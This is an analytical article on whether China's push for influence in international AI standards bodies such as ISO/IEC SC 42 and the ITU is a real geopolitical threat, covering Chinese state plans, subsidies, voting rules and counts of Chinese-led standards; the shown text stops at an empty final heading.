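# Is China's push in AI standards bodies a geopolitical threat or overstated?

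## AI standards, the bodies that write them, and the dispute over China

China's government wants Chinese companies, universities and research institutes to write more of the world's technical standards, including those for artificial intelligence. Some analysts in the United States see this as a bid to set the rules of the digital economy. Others reply that China gains much less from the effort than these analysts fear. The two sides disagree partly about China and partly about standards.

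### What an AI standard is

A technical standard is an agreed specification of how to build, test or manage a product or process. Following one is usually voluntary. The USB-C charging port is a standard that an industry consortium designed so that one manufacturer's cable would fit another manufacturer's phone, a property engineers call interoperability. According to a 2025 report on standardisation by the Dutch research institute Clingendael, an international standards body then adopted the specification, and the European Union later wrote it into law, so that since 2024 phones sold there have had to carry the port. Most international standards never become law in this way. Some specifications become de facto standards without any standards body approving them, because products that use them are everywhere. Clingendael's examples include Microsoft's operating system.

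ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, was published in 2023 and sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, names the people responsible, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, keeps records and audits itself periodically. An outside auditor can then certify the company. The standard does not specify how to build a model or what form its outputs should take, so two certified companies may well sell products that cannot exchange data.

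There are practical reasons for writing standards this way. Anyone can measure a port, but whether a hiring model treats applicants fairly depends on its training data, who uses it and for what, and the answer may change with the next update. A committee can agree more easily on what a careful developer ought to do than on a score that every system must reach. Regulators also want a standard they can cite. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) distinguish technical interoperability, where one system connects to another, from regulatory interoperability, where countries' rules overlap by design, for instance because several governments have built the same standard into their regulations. A management standard helps regulators achieve regulatory interoperability. They have many standards to choose from, as a dataset that Faveri and the legal scholar Gary Marchant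 compiled in 2024 holds more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related matters.

In the dispute over China, much of the worry about standards grew out of telecommunications, where a phone must follow the mobile network standard to connect. A company that doesn't follow an AI management standard just goes without a certificate, which matters little unless a regulator or a large customer asks to see one.

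### Who writes them

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are both based in Geneva. ISO covers industrial products and processes generally, and the IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national standards organisations, one per country, and not all of these are government bodies. Clingendael notes that private-sector memberships fund most of them. The American member of ISO, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit, while China's member, the Standardization Administration of China, is a government agency.

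Since 2017, ISO and IEC have written AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. National organisations can join as participating members, with formal influence over the drafting, or as observers. One national organisation also acts as the secretariat, which runs the subcommittee's business and can influence its agenda.

A standard at SC 42 typically starts when a national member proposes new work. If enough participating members support the proposal and offer experts, a working group takes it on. The experts are engineers, researchers, academics and sometimes public officials. They write and debate a draft, national organisations collect and submit comments from their countries, and the group revises the text. National members vote on later drafts, and ISO and the IEC publish the approved version. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical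 Standards*, write that developing a standard usually takes eighteen months to three years or longer across standards bodies. They add that the people who write the early drafts often have an outsized effect on the final text, which is one reason governments care about who brings those drafts.

ITU-T is the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency in which each member state has one vote. Companies can also join, but without such a vote. The whole union has 194 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations, according to ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity*. Work on a standard begins when a member submits a written contribution to one of ITU-T's study groups. Specialists in the group turn contributions into a draft, which the group sends for approval, with a formal consultation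 of member states if the text touches on policy or regulation. ITU-T calls the result a Recommendation. By August 2025 the ITU had published more than 150 standards related to AI, according to its secretary-general, whose figure Mok (2025) repeats in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*.

Companies often prefer standards bodies they can take part in directly, because these tend to move faster. Examples include the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's protocols, and 3GPP, a partnership of regional telecommunications bodies that writes the standards for mobile networks such as 5G.

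### How a standard might confer power

Money is the most concrete benefit. A patent is "standard-essential" if a standard can only be met by using the patented technique, and every manufacturer who follows the standard then owes the patent's owner a royalty. The owner also has a first-mover advantage, since its products already fit the standard while its rivals are redesigning theirs. Sheehan and Feldgoise, who are sceptical of the threat view, accept both points and add that a country whose firms hold a large share of the patents collects these benefits on a large scale. It is harder to see how this works for a standard like ISO/IEC 42001, because a duty to carry out a risk assessment offers little to charge royalties on.

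Lock-in means depending on a supplier because switching to products built to another standard costs too much. Sheehan and Feldgoise give the example of Chinese railway companies whose financing packages for projects abroad often require Chinese standards. If only Chinese firms make equipment to those standards, the host country has to go back to them for maintenance. Clingendael raises the same worry about digital infrastructure and adds a security concern. A technology's developers know its weak points, so if it becomes a worldwide standard, they may know how to exploit systems in other countries.

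The remaining argument is about values. A technical parameter can settle a political question without political debate. Suppose a facial recognition standard included ethnicity among the attributes a system should record about each face. Manufacturers who followed it would be selling a tool for ethnic profiling, whatever their intentions. Clingendael's real example is China's 2019 "New Internet Protocol" proposal, which set off international concern about surveillance. This argument applies to AI more easily than the other two, because a process standard also has to specify which harms a developer should look for and whose interests count.

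Under a 1994 World Trade Organization agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards. A voluntary standard may therefore later become the basis of a national rule.

### What the two sides claim

In 2020, Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the consultancy Horizon Advisory warned that Beijing had a strategy to control the rules the digital economy runs on. They linked this strategy to a research project called China Standards 2035. Sheehan and Feldgoise, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) see growing Chinese participation but little control. The CSET analysts distinguish AI from 5G on this point.

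The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Sheehan and Feldgoise do not regard the Chinese Communist Party as a trustworthy actor in these bodies, and they cite reports of Chinese participants receiving instructions on how to vote. But anyone pushing a bad standard has to get the committee to pass it and then get companies to use it, and Sheehan and Feldgoise think most attempts fail at one of those two steps. They acknowledge that some scholars think even influence won entirely within the rules adds to the power of the Chinese party-state, and their argument does not rule this out. If those scholars are right, showing that China rarely cheats is not enough to show that its influence is harmless.

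Taken apart, the threat claim is a chain with three links:

- State plans produce participation: government targets and money bring more Chinese experts and proposals into the committees.
- Participation produces published standards that carry Chinese preferences.
- Published standards shape markets and values, because companies and governments adopt them.

The whole claim needs all three. A government can fill a committee with its experts and still have their drafts rejected, or publish dozens of standards that nobody follows. Success in one technology also proves little about another. A Chinese company's 5G royalties show what standards can do in mobile networks, where devices must connect, but the case for AI needs separate evidence.

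### The threat view in US policy

The White House has adopted at least part of the threat view. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains a passage headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The administration lists organisations that have proposed frameworks or strategies for AI, including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the ITU. It objects that too many of these efforts have favoured burdensome regulation, promoted codes of conduct at odds with American values, or come under the influence of Chinese companies "attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance". Despite the heading, only the last of these three complaints is about China, and the administration gives no example of it. The passage also does not name ISO or the IEC, the parent bodies of SC 42.

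The plan's only remedy is for the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The passage sets no target for American participation in standards committees and provides no money for it, although Sheehan and Feldgoise had urged Washington to strengthen that participation. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) lists this as one of five areas in which the plan relies on standards, and the other four are mainly domestic matters such as data quality and data centre security. In the same part of the plan, the administration also aims to spread American AI standards around the world, an ambition similar to the one it finds threatening in China.

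Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China's government released its own global AI governance plan and promised to support AI standards under the ITU. Mok, a researcher at Stanford, interprets this as an attempt to move AI standards into a forum where governments lead and companies and civil society have little say. That gives the US government a reason to care about the ITU in particular, and most of its actions since then have concerned that agency.

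Washington's clearest success was the re-election of Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's American secretary-general. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had endorsed her for a second term well over a year before the vote. Mok thought that China might back a challenger from the Global South and that the United States could struggle to win, but no challenger appeared. Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* reports that she took 164 of 173 votes in November 2026, at the ITU's four-yearly conference in Doha. A Japanese official, Seizo Onoe, will lead the standardisation arm. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026), a former US official who worked on internet governance, counts the result as a win for democratic governments. Alexander also records that China, like the United States, won seats on the ITU's Council and its Radio Regulations Board.

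The American position on the ITU's AI work has hardened. The ITU's resolution on AI, Resolution 214, dates from 2022 and grew partly out of a proposal by the United States and Canada. Australia, Canada and the United States' *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024) sought a new resolution on ITU-T's AI standards work in support of telecommunications. Before Doha, however, the United States proposed rewriting Resolution 214. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, a critical post by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, the American text would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", delete references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Rutkowski describes the rival proposals, including one from China, India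 and Viet Nam, as modest.

The shift since 2024 may be smaller than it looks, since a government can want ITU-T to write technical specifications for networks and still want the ITU to stay out of AI ethics. That line would be awkward to draw in practice, because ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) groups the agency's AI activities under three pillars, one of which covers both standards and policy. A ban on governance work would deny China a forum it favours, but it would also apply to every other member, and it answers the complaint about regulation better than the complaint about Chinese companies. The administration has also opposed UN work on AI outside the standards bodies. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted in the General Assembly against a scientific panel on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact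 of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

Such isolation is a disadvantage in a body where each state has one vote. CEPA's *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters* argued that American delegates in Doha would be left out of the conversation if they reflexively rejected certain phrases. Some in Congress think the administration is not even taking part properly. IANS's *US senators warn of China threat to 6G* (2026) reports that two senators pressed it in October to name the head of its delegation to a 2027 telecommunications conference in Shanghai, though they were worried about 6G and satellite rules, not AI.

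The Doha conference closed on 27 November 2026. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists support for developing international AI standards among the priorities that governments agreed on, so the ITU keeps a role in the field. The public can't see how much of the American rewrite survived, because only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts, which 158 governments signed (CircleID, *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*).

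## What China plans and how the state supports it

Chinese leaders have issued national plans for standardisation since at least 2015, but few are mainly about AI. The argument that China's push is a threat starts with the claim that these plans put more Chinese experts and proposals into international committees. How far a plan can do this depends on who issued it, who has to carry it out and what it orders them to do.

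### The 2015 plan and China Standards 2035

In March 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a reform of the standards system. ANSI's *China's State Council Announces Plan for Standardization Reform* (2015) lists a central coordinating mechanism among the reform's measures. In December the council's General Office issued a development plan for 2016 to 2020, which the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department passed on to local traders in *Commercial Information Circular No. 1259/2015* (2015). The government's summary, *China to build modern standardization system by 2020* (2015), mentions 9,000 new standards and an average drafting time of less than 24 months. The plan also aimed for an "internationally influential" system by 2020, according to USITO's *National Five-Year Plan For Standardization System Released*.

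China Standards 2035 was a research project meant to inform a later national strategy, and nobody had to follow its results. The Standardization Administration of China started it on 1 March 2018, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering did most of the research. SESEC (2019), a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports that the first stage mostly gathered opinions from experts, companies and officials.

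### The April 2020 warning

De La Bruyère and Picarsic drew American attention to the project in an April 2020 TechCrunch article, which IPS News republished as *China's next plan to dominate international tech standards*. Their firm had translated the Chinese Standardization Administration's task list for the year, "Main Points of National Standardization Work in 2020", and analysed it alongside two years of planning statements. In one of these, from 2018, the standards official Dai Hong said that global technical standards were still forming and that this gave China a chance to overtake the rest of the world.

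De La Bruyère and Picarsic's best evidence is a passage in which the Standardization Administration wanted an international classification standard for civilian drones to help the Chinese industry "occupy the technical commanding heights". They also noticed that the project's priority industries overlapped with those of Made in China 2025, an industrial policy for advanced manufacturing, so they called China Standards 2035 its successor. In their view, Beijing had gained a foothold in making certain goods and would now write the rules for producing and trading them, and control of those rules would give it coercive power over other countries.

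The drone passage shows officials seeking commercial advantage through an international standard, but the step from commercial advantage to coercive power is de La Bruyère and Picarsic's own inference. They acknowledged that the details of the strategy were still unpublished. They also say little about AI. The priority fields they list include integrated circuits, solar power and new materials, and the closest to AI is unmanned vehicles.

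The Chinese text also gives China Standards 2035 a smaller role than they did. In the Standardization Administration's *Main Points of National Standardization Work in 2020* (2020), the first task is to set up a drafting group with members from the regions and industry departments. The group was to absorb the results of China Standards 2035, hear opinions from all sides and then write a national strategy. The task list was still an instruction. The Standardization Administration sent it to provincial regulators, central government departments, industry associations and the military's equipment department, and told them to implement it conscientiously in light of their own circumstances.

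### Wilson's reply and the fight inside the bureaucracy

Before the strategy came out, Wilson replied in *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination* that plans of this kind are "part inspirational, part aspirational, and part chest-puffing propaganda", and that Washington was wrong to believe them. Wilson compared Made in China 2025 to a coach's speech before a game, but conceded that its subsidies were a real concern. Wilson also argued that companies choose which voluntary standards to use, and keep choosing as technology changes, so Beijing would have to win over the world's engineers repeatedly.

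Both sides had something to gain. Horizon Advisory is a consultancy on Chinese strategy, and its clients pay to hear about things like a little-noticed Chinese plan with global ambitions. Wilson worked for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of global technology companies. Many such companies want to keep selling in China, and Wilson complains in the post about American tariffs as well as alarmism.

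Carnegie researchers Sheehan and Feldgoise later found that the project's recommendations leaned towards a stronger role for industry within a system the state would still guide. The proposals set off intense infighting, and the government never fully adopted them. According to *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* (Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson, 2021), the fiercest opponents included other ministries and local standards bureaus, which saw the plan as a threat to their power to set standards.

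This is hard to reconcile with the "clear, deliberate strategic progression" that de La Bruyère and Picarsic saw, but it weakens their wider concern less. As Sheehan and colleagues point out, no government employs enough specialists to write all the standards a modern economy needs, so bringing in companies may make a state-centred system more capable.

### What the 2021 Outline orders

The strategy finally appeared in October 2021 as the National Standardization Development Outline. CSET's English translation, *National Standardization Development Outline* (2021), names the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council as its issuers, and no Chinese body has more authority over officials than these two. The text in SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021) requires every province to set up a leadership mechanism for standardisation and make standardisation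 part of the government's performance evaluation. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Action Plan for Implementing the National Standardization Development Outline (2024–2025)* (2024) is a two-year plan for carrying out the Outline, issued in March 2024 by eighteen bodies, including the central bank and the ministry of public security.

So the Outline binds officials, and Wilson's comparison with a motivational speech doesn't fit it well. But the Outline places no duty on foreign committees, and it mostly encourages Chinese companies rather than orders them to act. It is also mainly about China. Only three of its 35 sections are mainly about international work, while others cover farming, care for the elderly and rural toilets. AI comes first in a list of research fields that includes quantum information and biotechnology.

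SESEC's *China Standardization* (2026) finds that China met most of its targets for 2025 because officials had to meet performance indicators. But the government has since cancelled several domestic schemes, including the "Top Runner" programme for company standards, which the Outline had expressly required officials to implement.

### The 85 percent goal

The Outline's best-known target is that by 2025 the "conversion rate of international standards into domestic standards" should exceed 85 percent, in SESEC's translation. Analysts usually describe this as 85 percent alignment between domestic and international standards, but the target is narrower. For example, if a field has 100 international standards and 300 Chinese ones, and 85 of the Chinese standards are converted from international ones, the conversion rate is 85 percent, but only about 28 percent of the Chinese standards have an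 international counterpart.

Sheehan and Feldgoise called 85 percent alignment unrealistic in 2023, but Li Aixian, a former deputy head of China's national standards institute, now puts the adoption rate above 94 percent, according to SESEC. They are probably measuring different things, which may be because the Outline contains no formula for the rate.

China also has some latitude in what counts as adopting an international standard. SESEC's *Understand China’s Administrative Measures for the Adoption of International Standards* (2025) translates an official explanation of rules that took effect in June 2025. The rules define international standards as those from ISO, the IEC or the ITU. Chinese drafters can adopt one identically, with only editorial changes, or in modified form. A modified version must keep most of the content, and the drafters must state and justify the differences. National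 security is an accepted reason for a difference.

On its face, the target commits China to importing rules written by international committees, but some of those rules could be China's own. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe how China can push a domestic standard through ITU-T, where procedures are weak, and then require it at home as an "international" standard, which puts foreign companies at a disadvantage. If China then adopted that standard nationally, it could count towards the rate. Sheehan and colleagues advise giving the rate little weight because it is so easy to manipulate, and it is poor evidence for either side.

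### The documents on AI

China's ambition to lead is clearest in its AI documents. In January 2018 the China Electronics Standardization Institute, part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a white paper on AI standards. Zhu (2024), in *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, summarises the white paper's argument that international work on AI standards had barely begun, so a country that moved quickly could become a leader. Beijing hosted a major international meeting on AI standards that April, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*.

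In 2024 the same ministry and three other agencies issued guidelines for a national system of AI standards. The guidelines set targets of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and Chinese participation in more than 20 international ones. They steer the committees that plan and draft standards but don't legally bind companies. The international target is modest, since participating in a standard is much easier than leading one.

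China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is not binding inside or outside China. In it, the government calls for dialogue between national standards authorities and faster work on safety, industry and ethics standards through the ITU, ISO and the IEC. The inclusion of ISO and the IEC slightly weakens Mok's reading of the plan as a move towards the ITU. The plan is a diplomatic appeal, and anything that comes of it will have to go through those bodies' ordinary procedures.

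### How the support works

The Chinese government pays companies for standards work, but what it pays for varies. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe subsidies for each proposal a company submits to an international body, and elsewhere for each international standard "proposed or set". Clingendael reports annual incentives from central and regional governments for companies that lead the development of a standard. A company paid on submission rather than publication can profit from a bad proposal without getting it past a committee. Neither source gives amounts, so it is hard to know whether the payments only cover expenses such as an engineer's travel or are large enough to make submitting proposals profitable in itself.

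The Outline promises rewards for important technical standards, though it doesn't mention payments per proposal. It also tells all regions and departments to strengthen financial support, which the International Trade Administration's *China National Standardization Development* interprets as a call for subsidies, especially in emerging technologies. The Outline brings standardisation into universities and vocational schools to produce specialists who know the international rules. Sheehan and Feldgoise write that the government also supplies some companies directly with money and technical talent for drafting strong proposals, which gives them a head start on the early text.

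The Standardization Administration represents China in ISO and the IEC, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology represents it in the ITU. The Standardization Administration also runs domestic "mirror committees", which follow the international ones. Each one reviews international drafts, collects comments from Chinese experts and settles the national position before a vote. Clingendael notes that the United States and the EU use mirror committees too, so having them is not a sign of manipulation.

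For AI, most of this work goes through the China Electronics Standardization Institute. It houses the secretariats of the main national committees on AI and cybersecurity. Zhu found that all the national AI standards in force came out under its name, but companies and academic institutes drafted them. Zhu calls the arrangement "enterprise-led and state-guided". The state also helps some companies set de facto standards. It has picked 23 firms for a "national AI team" and given some of them resources, such as public medical data for Tencent. These firms run open platforms for smaller ones, which gradually come to depend on their tools.

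Zhu gives an example of state guidance shaping a standard. The cybersecurity committee's standard for generative AI lists the main security risks of training data and generated content, starting with violations of "core socialist values". The committee took this list directly from a regulation that seven government departments had issued. The example shows that the state can decide the politically sensitive part of a standard while companies do most of the drafting. But the standard is domestic, so it doesn't show that China could get the same clause through SC 42.

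### Does paying for quantity produce weak proposals?

Wilson argues that subsidies encourage poor proposals, as do Sheehan and Feldgoise, and practitioners told Clingendael much the same. Sheehan and Feldgoise report complaints that Chinese participants make dozens of poor proposals in ITU-T subcommittees, often just to collect the subsidy. This is plausible, but nearly all the evidence is testimony from people who sit on committees with Chinese competitors. A proper test would compare subsidised proposals with unsubsidised ones from similar companies.

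Huawei had made more than 35,000 proposals to 3GPP, and one-quarter won approval, according to the Electronics India press report *From lightbulbs to 5G, China battles West for control*. Nobody can say whether that rate is low without knowing the approval rates of Huawei's rivals. The figure also covers mobile networks rather than AI, and a company that gets more than 8,000 proposals accepted is clearly not making them just to collect subsidies. Wilson, as well as Sheehan and Feldgoise, themselves say that some Chinese proposals are very good.

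Experience within China offers some indirect support for this. Chinese industry associations have published more than 122,000 standards, including over 400 on drones, and SESEC reports that many of these associations put speed and quantity first. The authorities have since abolished nearly 2,000 "zombie standards" that nobody used. The Party and the State Council had evidently seen the problem by 2021, when their Outline called for a shift from "quantity and scale" to quality.

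I would not conclude that weak proposals are harmless.

They use up committee time, and according to Sheehan and Feldgoise, they have helped drive some American companies out of ITU-T. Each departure leaves Chinese participants with less competition.

### What Chinese officials complain about

In October 2025 Premier Li Qiang led a State Council study session on standards. According to a SESEC account based on material from Li Aixian, the Standardization Administration identified "limited global influence" as one of China's problems in this area. China has only around 20 globally influential industry-led standards organisations and lacks experts who combine technical knowledge with language and diplomatic skills. More than half of the specialised smaller firms in one survey had never helped write even a national standard. The administration also thinks China has too few standards in some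 fields, including AI.

Chinese researchers outside the central government give similar accounts. Lu (2025), of a provincial standards institute, writes in *Research on the Development of International Standards of China* that China's voice has grown but is still relatively weak. Sun (2025), in *China's Participation in the Global Governance of International Standards*, also sees growing influence and recommends that the government provide better financial incentives and professional coordination.

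These complaints support the threat view on intentions, since officials who regret their lack of influence want more of it. They also support the sceptics' view on results, because they suggest that China's influence is still limited. They should be discounted somewhat, though, as a standards agency that reports having little influence is also making a case for its own budget and authority.

The complaints about coordination are harder to dismiss, because they point to disorder within the government itself. Smart televisions in China are covered by a national standard and by separate standards from the broadcasting, finance, electronics and communications industries. In 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up 13 technical committees, including one on AI, although the Standardization Administration already had an AI committee. SESEC describes a "power battle" between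 ministries. The two bodies meant to coordinate China's AI standards are now partly rivals, and the ministry's own institute houses the older committee's secretariat.

Beijing is trying to fix this with a reform, begun in 2025, that is cutting local and association standards and strengthening central coordination. SESEC expects the system, which has relatively limited resources, to produce fewer, better-targeted standards. If the same happens in international work, committees there may receive fewer weak Chinese proposals, and sceptics of the threat will have to rely less on the proposals' poor quality as an argument.

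## How much control seats, proposals and votes give China

Every proposal needs committee approval, and how hard that is to get depends on who votes. China has one vote in ISO and the IEC, however many engineers it sends, but in 3GPP each Chinese member company has its own vote.

### What it takes to pass a draft

In ISO and the IEC, the main vote is on a late version of the text called the "enquiry draft". It passes if two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against, according to the organisations' directives, which *DIS rules* quotes in a guide to a 2009 ballot.

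Suppose 30 participating members vote yes or no, and nobody else votes. The one-quarter limit on votes against is then 7.5, so a draft passes with seven against and fails with eight. Passing therefore takes 23 votes in favour, which also meets the two-thirds requirement of 20. China has one of the 30 votes, so it needs 22 other countries to vote with it to pass a draft and seven to block one.

The two-thirds condition matters when countries outside the committee also vote. If ten of them supported the draft, there would be 40 votes in total and the draft would survive ten against, so 20 of the 30 participants would be enough. Even with more outside support, the draft would need 20 participants in favour, because that is two-thirds of the 30.

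SC 42 is larger, with 49 participating members. If they all voted and nobody else did, a draft would need 37 votes to pass, and 13 countries could block it. Because blocking takes far fewer votes than passing, China, like the United States, can expect to block other countries' drafts more often than it can impose its own.

3GPP normally works by consensus, but if its members vote, its working procedures require 71 percent of the votes cast to pass a proposal. If 30 companies vote and ten of them are Chinese, those ten can block any proposal by voting together, since nine votes against are enough. To pass one, they need the votes of 12 foreign companies. In an ISO ballot, the same ten companies would share China's single vote.

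ITU-T approves a standard with policy or regulatory implications only if no government at the meeting opposes it, so China can't force one past an American objection. A technical standard passes without a vote if a study group agrees that it is ready and nobody sends a substantive comment within the next four weeks. A country can therefore gain a good deal through technical standards if its rivals have stopped paying attention.

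### De La Bruyère's count

Countries can influence a standard's text well before the vote, and de La Bruyère's 2022 chapter on standards, in de La Bruyère, Strub and Marek's *China's Digital Ambitions*, focuses on who holds posts and who makes proposals. China held 73 percent more ISO committee secretariats in 2020 than in 2011. In the IEC, its total rose by 67 percent between 2012 and 2020, while the American and Japanese totals barely changed. The number of Chinese-led standards in the two organisations roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2020, reaching 788.

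China's position was stronger in telecommunications:

| | China | Total | Next country |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T management posts | 34 | 225 | South Korea, under 20 |
| Contributions to one ITU-T meeting, October 2021 | 53 | 94 | South Korea, 21 |
| 3GPP chairs and vice-chairs | 15 | 44 | United States, 9 |

The first row shows a clear lead over any other single country, but 15 percent of the posts is far too few for control. The second row covers a single meeting of a study group on smart cities and the internet of things, and de La Bruyère doesn't report how many of the 53 contributions ended up in a standard. She notes that 14 of the 15 Chinese organisations behind them were state-owned, which makes it more plausible that they were following a common plan.

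Her own figures for the committees closest to AI are much lower. In JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology that includes SC 42, China led none of the 22 subcommittees and three of the 17 working groups.

De La Bruyère agreed with the sceptics that Chinese-led standards made up only about 2 percent of the international total, and she conceded at the time that Beijing's influence "remains limited". But she objected that the sceptics ignored the rate of growth. She also argued that China can do more with each seat than other countries can. The Standardization Administration of China oversees at least fifteen "innovation bases" where companies refine their proposals before taking them abroad. An ISO delegate told her that "other countries' delegates act like individuals. China's act like a group."

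Sheehan and Feldgoise's figures for ISO weaken the growth argument. They count 69 Chinese secretariats in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016. If both sets of figures are right, most of the rise happened before 2016 and then stopped. De La Bruyère ranks China second, behind Germany, whereas Sheehan and Feldgoise rank it sixth, behind Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan. The sixth-place ranking is safer to use because Sheehan and Feldgoise give a number and a year for it, while de La Bruyère gives neither for the second-place ranking.

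China's membership of ISO committees has grown more steadily than its leadership of them. It sat on 465 committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, the third-highest total, but the number it runs has not kept growing.

### Does a secretariat produce standards?

About half of the ISO committees with a Chinese secretariat published a standard that China had recommended in 2019 or 2020, compared with about a quarter of all ISO committees. De La Bruyère offers this as evidence that leadership brings influence. Leadership could plausibly have this effect, since chairs can decide where and when a committee meets, and one delegate told her that a chair with an agenda can steer the conversation.

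But China is likely to volunteer for secretariats in fields where it has a large industry, and that industry would submit proposals anyway. Sometimes the secretariat and the proposals come from the same initiative. According to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026), an article on whether Chinese-led AI standards are used abroad, China founded an ISO committee on innovative logistics, took its secretariat and then proposed a guide to smart warehousing there. Holding the secretariat may have helped the guide advance, but China's interest in logistics explains both the secretariat and the proposal.

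De La Bruyère's figures can't separate the two explanations. A fairer test would compare how often the same committees accepted Chinese proposals before and after a Chinese secretariat took over. The existing figures also mean that half of the committees with a Chinese secretariat published no Chinese-recommended standard in two years, so holding the post doesn't guarantee that one will be published.

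### China's place in SC 42

The United States has held both the chair and the secretariat of SC 42 from the start. ISO lists ANSI as the secretariat and Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. But nationality is a crude guide to allegiance. When the subcommittee was new, ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) introduced Diab as a senior director at Huawei, so a count of seats by country would have credited the chair to the United States even though he worked for a Chinese company.

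Over 800 experts take part in SC 42's work, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), an account of a meeting of China's mirror committee, gives the number of Chinese experts as over 100. That is roughly one expert in eight, a large share for one of 75 countries but far short of a majority.

The Chinese press now gives a figure of 155 for SC 42, but this counts registrations, so an expert who sits in two groups appears twice. People's Daily Overseas Edition also reports that China holds 40 percent of the convenorships, the posts that run working groups. This is correct for the five ordinary working groups, of which China leads two. The September 2025 business plan still listed an American as convenor of one of those two, the group on data, but by December SESEC listed a Chinese convenor. But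 SC 42 also runs six joint groups with other committees, and the business plan names no Chinese convenor for any of them, so China's share of all eleven groups is about 18 percent.

According to SESEC, Chinese experts led the development of six published SC 42 documents and are leading another five in progress. A few months earlier, SC 42 had published 40 documents and was working on 61, so China led about 15 percent of the finished work and 8 percent of the work under way. Only two of the six published documents are full international standards, one on managing data quality and one on knowledge engineering. Two are technical specifications, which are more provisional, and two are technical reports, which provide information but set no requirements.

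One of the five unfinished projects, guidance on the risks of generative AI, offers rare evidence of how much control leading a project gives. Alibaba Cloud staff contribute to the international draft and were also the main drafters of a Chinese national standard on the same subject. At the December 2025 meeting, they planned to borrow the international draft's framework for the national standard. But their expert said that the draft's technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China, and that the changes would be too large for the national standard to count as an adoption of the international one. Many Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national version first.

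The amount Alibaba Cloud has to rewrite suggests that leading a project does not let China write its own rules into the text. Other countries' experts may have shaped the draft, or the Chinese drafters may have left out domestic requirements they knew would never pass. Either way, the project leader had to produce a text the other members could accept.

### The 78 Chinese-led standards

China's government claims a much larger role in AI standards than SC 42's list suggests. On 24 November 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Of these, 29 are foundational, covering areas such as data governance and human-computer interaction, and 49 are for particular sectors, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Wang (2026), in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, says all 78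 are in ISO and the IEC.

Even if all 11 projects that SESEC listed are among the 78, most of the 78 must be outside SC 42 unless China has started dozens of projects there within a year. Fifteen Chinese technical bodies coordinate the 49 sector standards, and the examples that officials gave come from committees on cities, factories, logistics and water. China has more formal power in some of these committees. For instance, it provides the secretariat for three subcommittees of the joint committee on sustainable cities.

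The number also mixes finished work with work that has barely begun. The administration gave no breakdown by stage, but its examples cover nearly the whole process:

- Published: the first part of a series on predictive maintenance of industrial equipment, two standards on smart water management and one on data for city models.
- In final draft: several standards on affective computing, which concerns systems that detect and respond to people's emotions.
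- Approved as projects: a standard on AI in running smart cities, with experts from 16 countries, and the smart warehousing guide.
- Proposed or at a preliminary stage: security for companies that run large language models, and interfaces that people control with their eyes.

Xinhua calls the generative AI guidance a "proposal" and says China developed it jointly with several other countries. It is therefore accurate to say that China "led" the work, but this is easily mistaken for saying that China wrote and published the guidance. The administration is also having 78 of China's national AI standards translated into 12 languages, which adds to the confusion because the translated standards are still domestic, not international.

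The Chinese government has given examples of Chinese participation in ITU-T standards, but no total. An official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says in Economic Daily's *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) that Chinese organisations worked on ITU standards on evaluating foundation models and on AI systems with physical bodies, such as robots. The ministry plans to propose more standards at the ITU, including some on how AI agents work together.

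### Voting as a bloc

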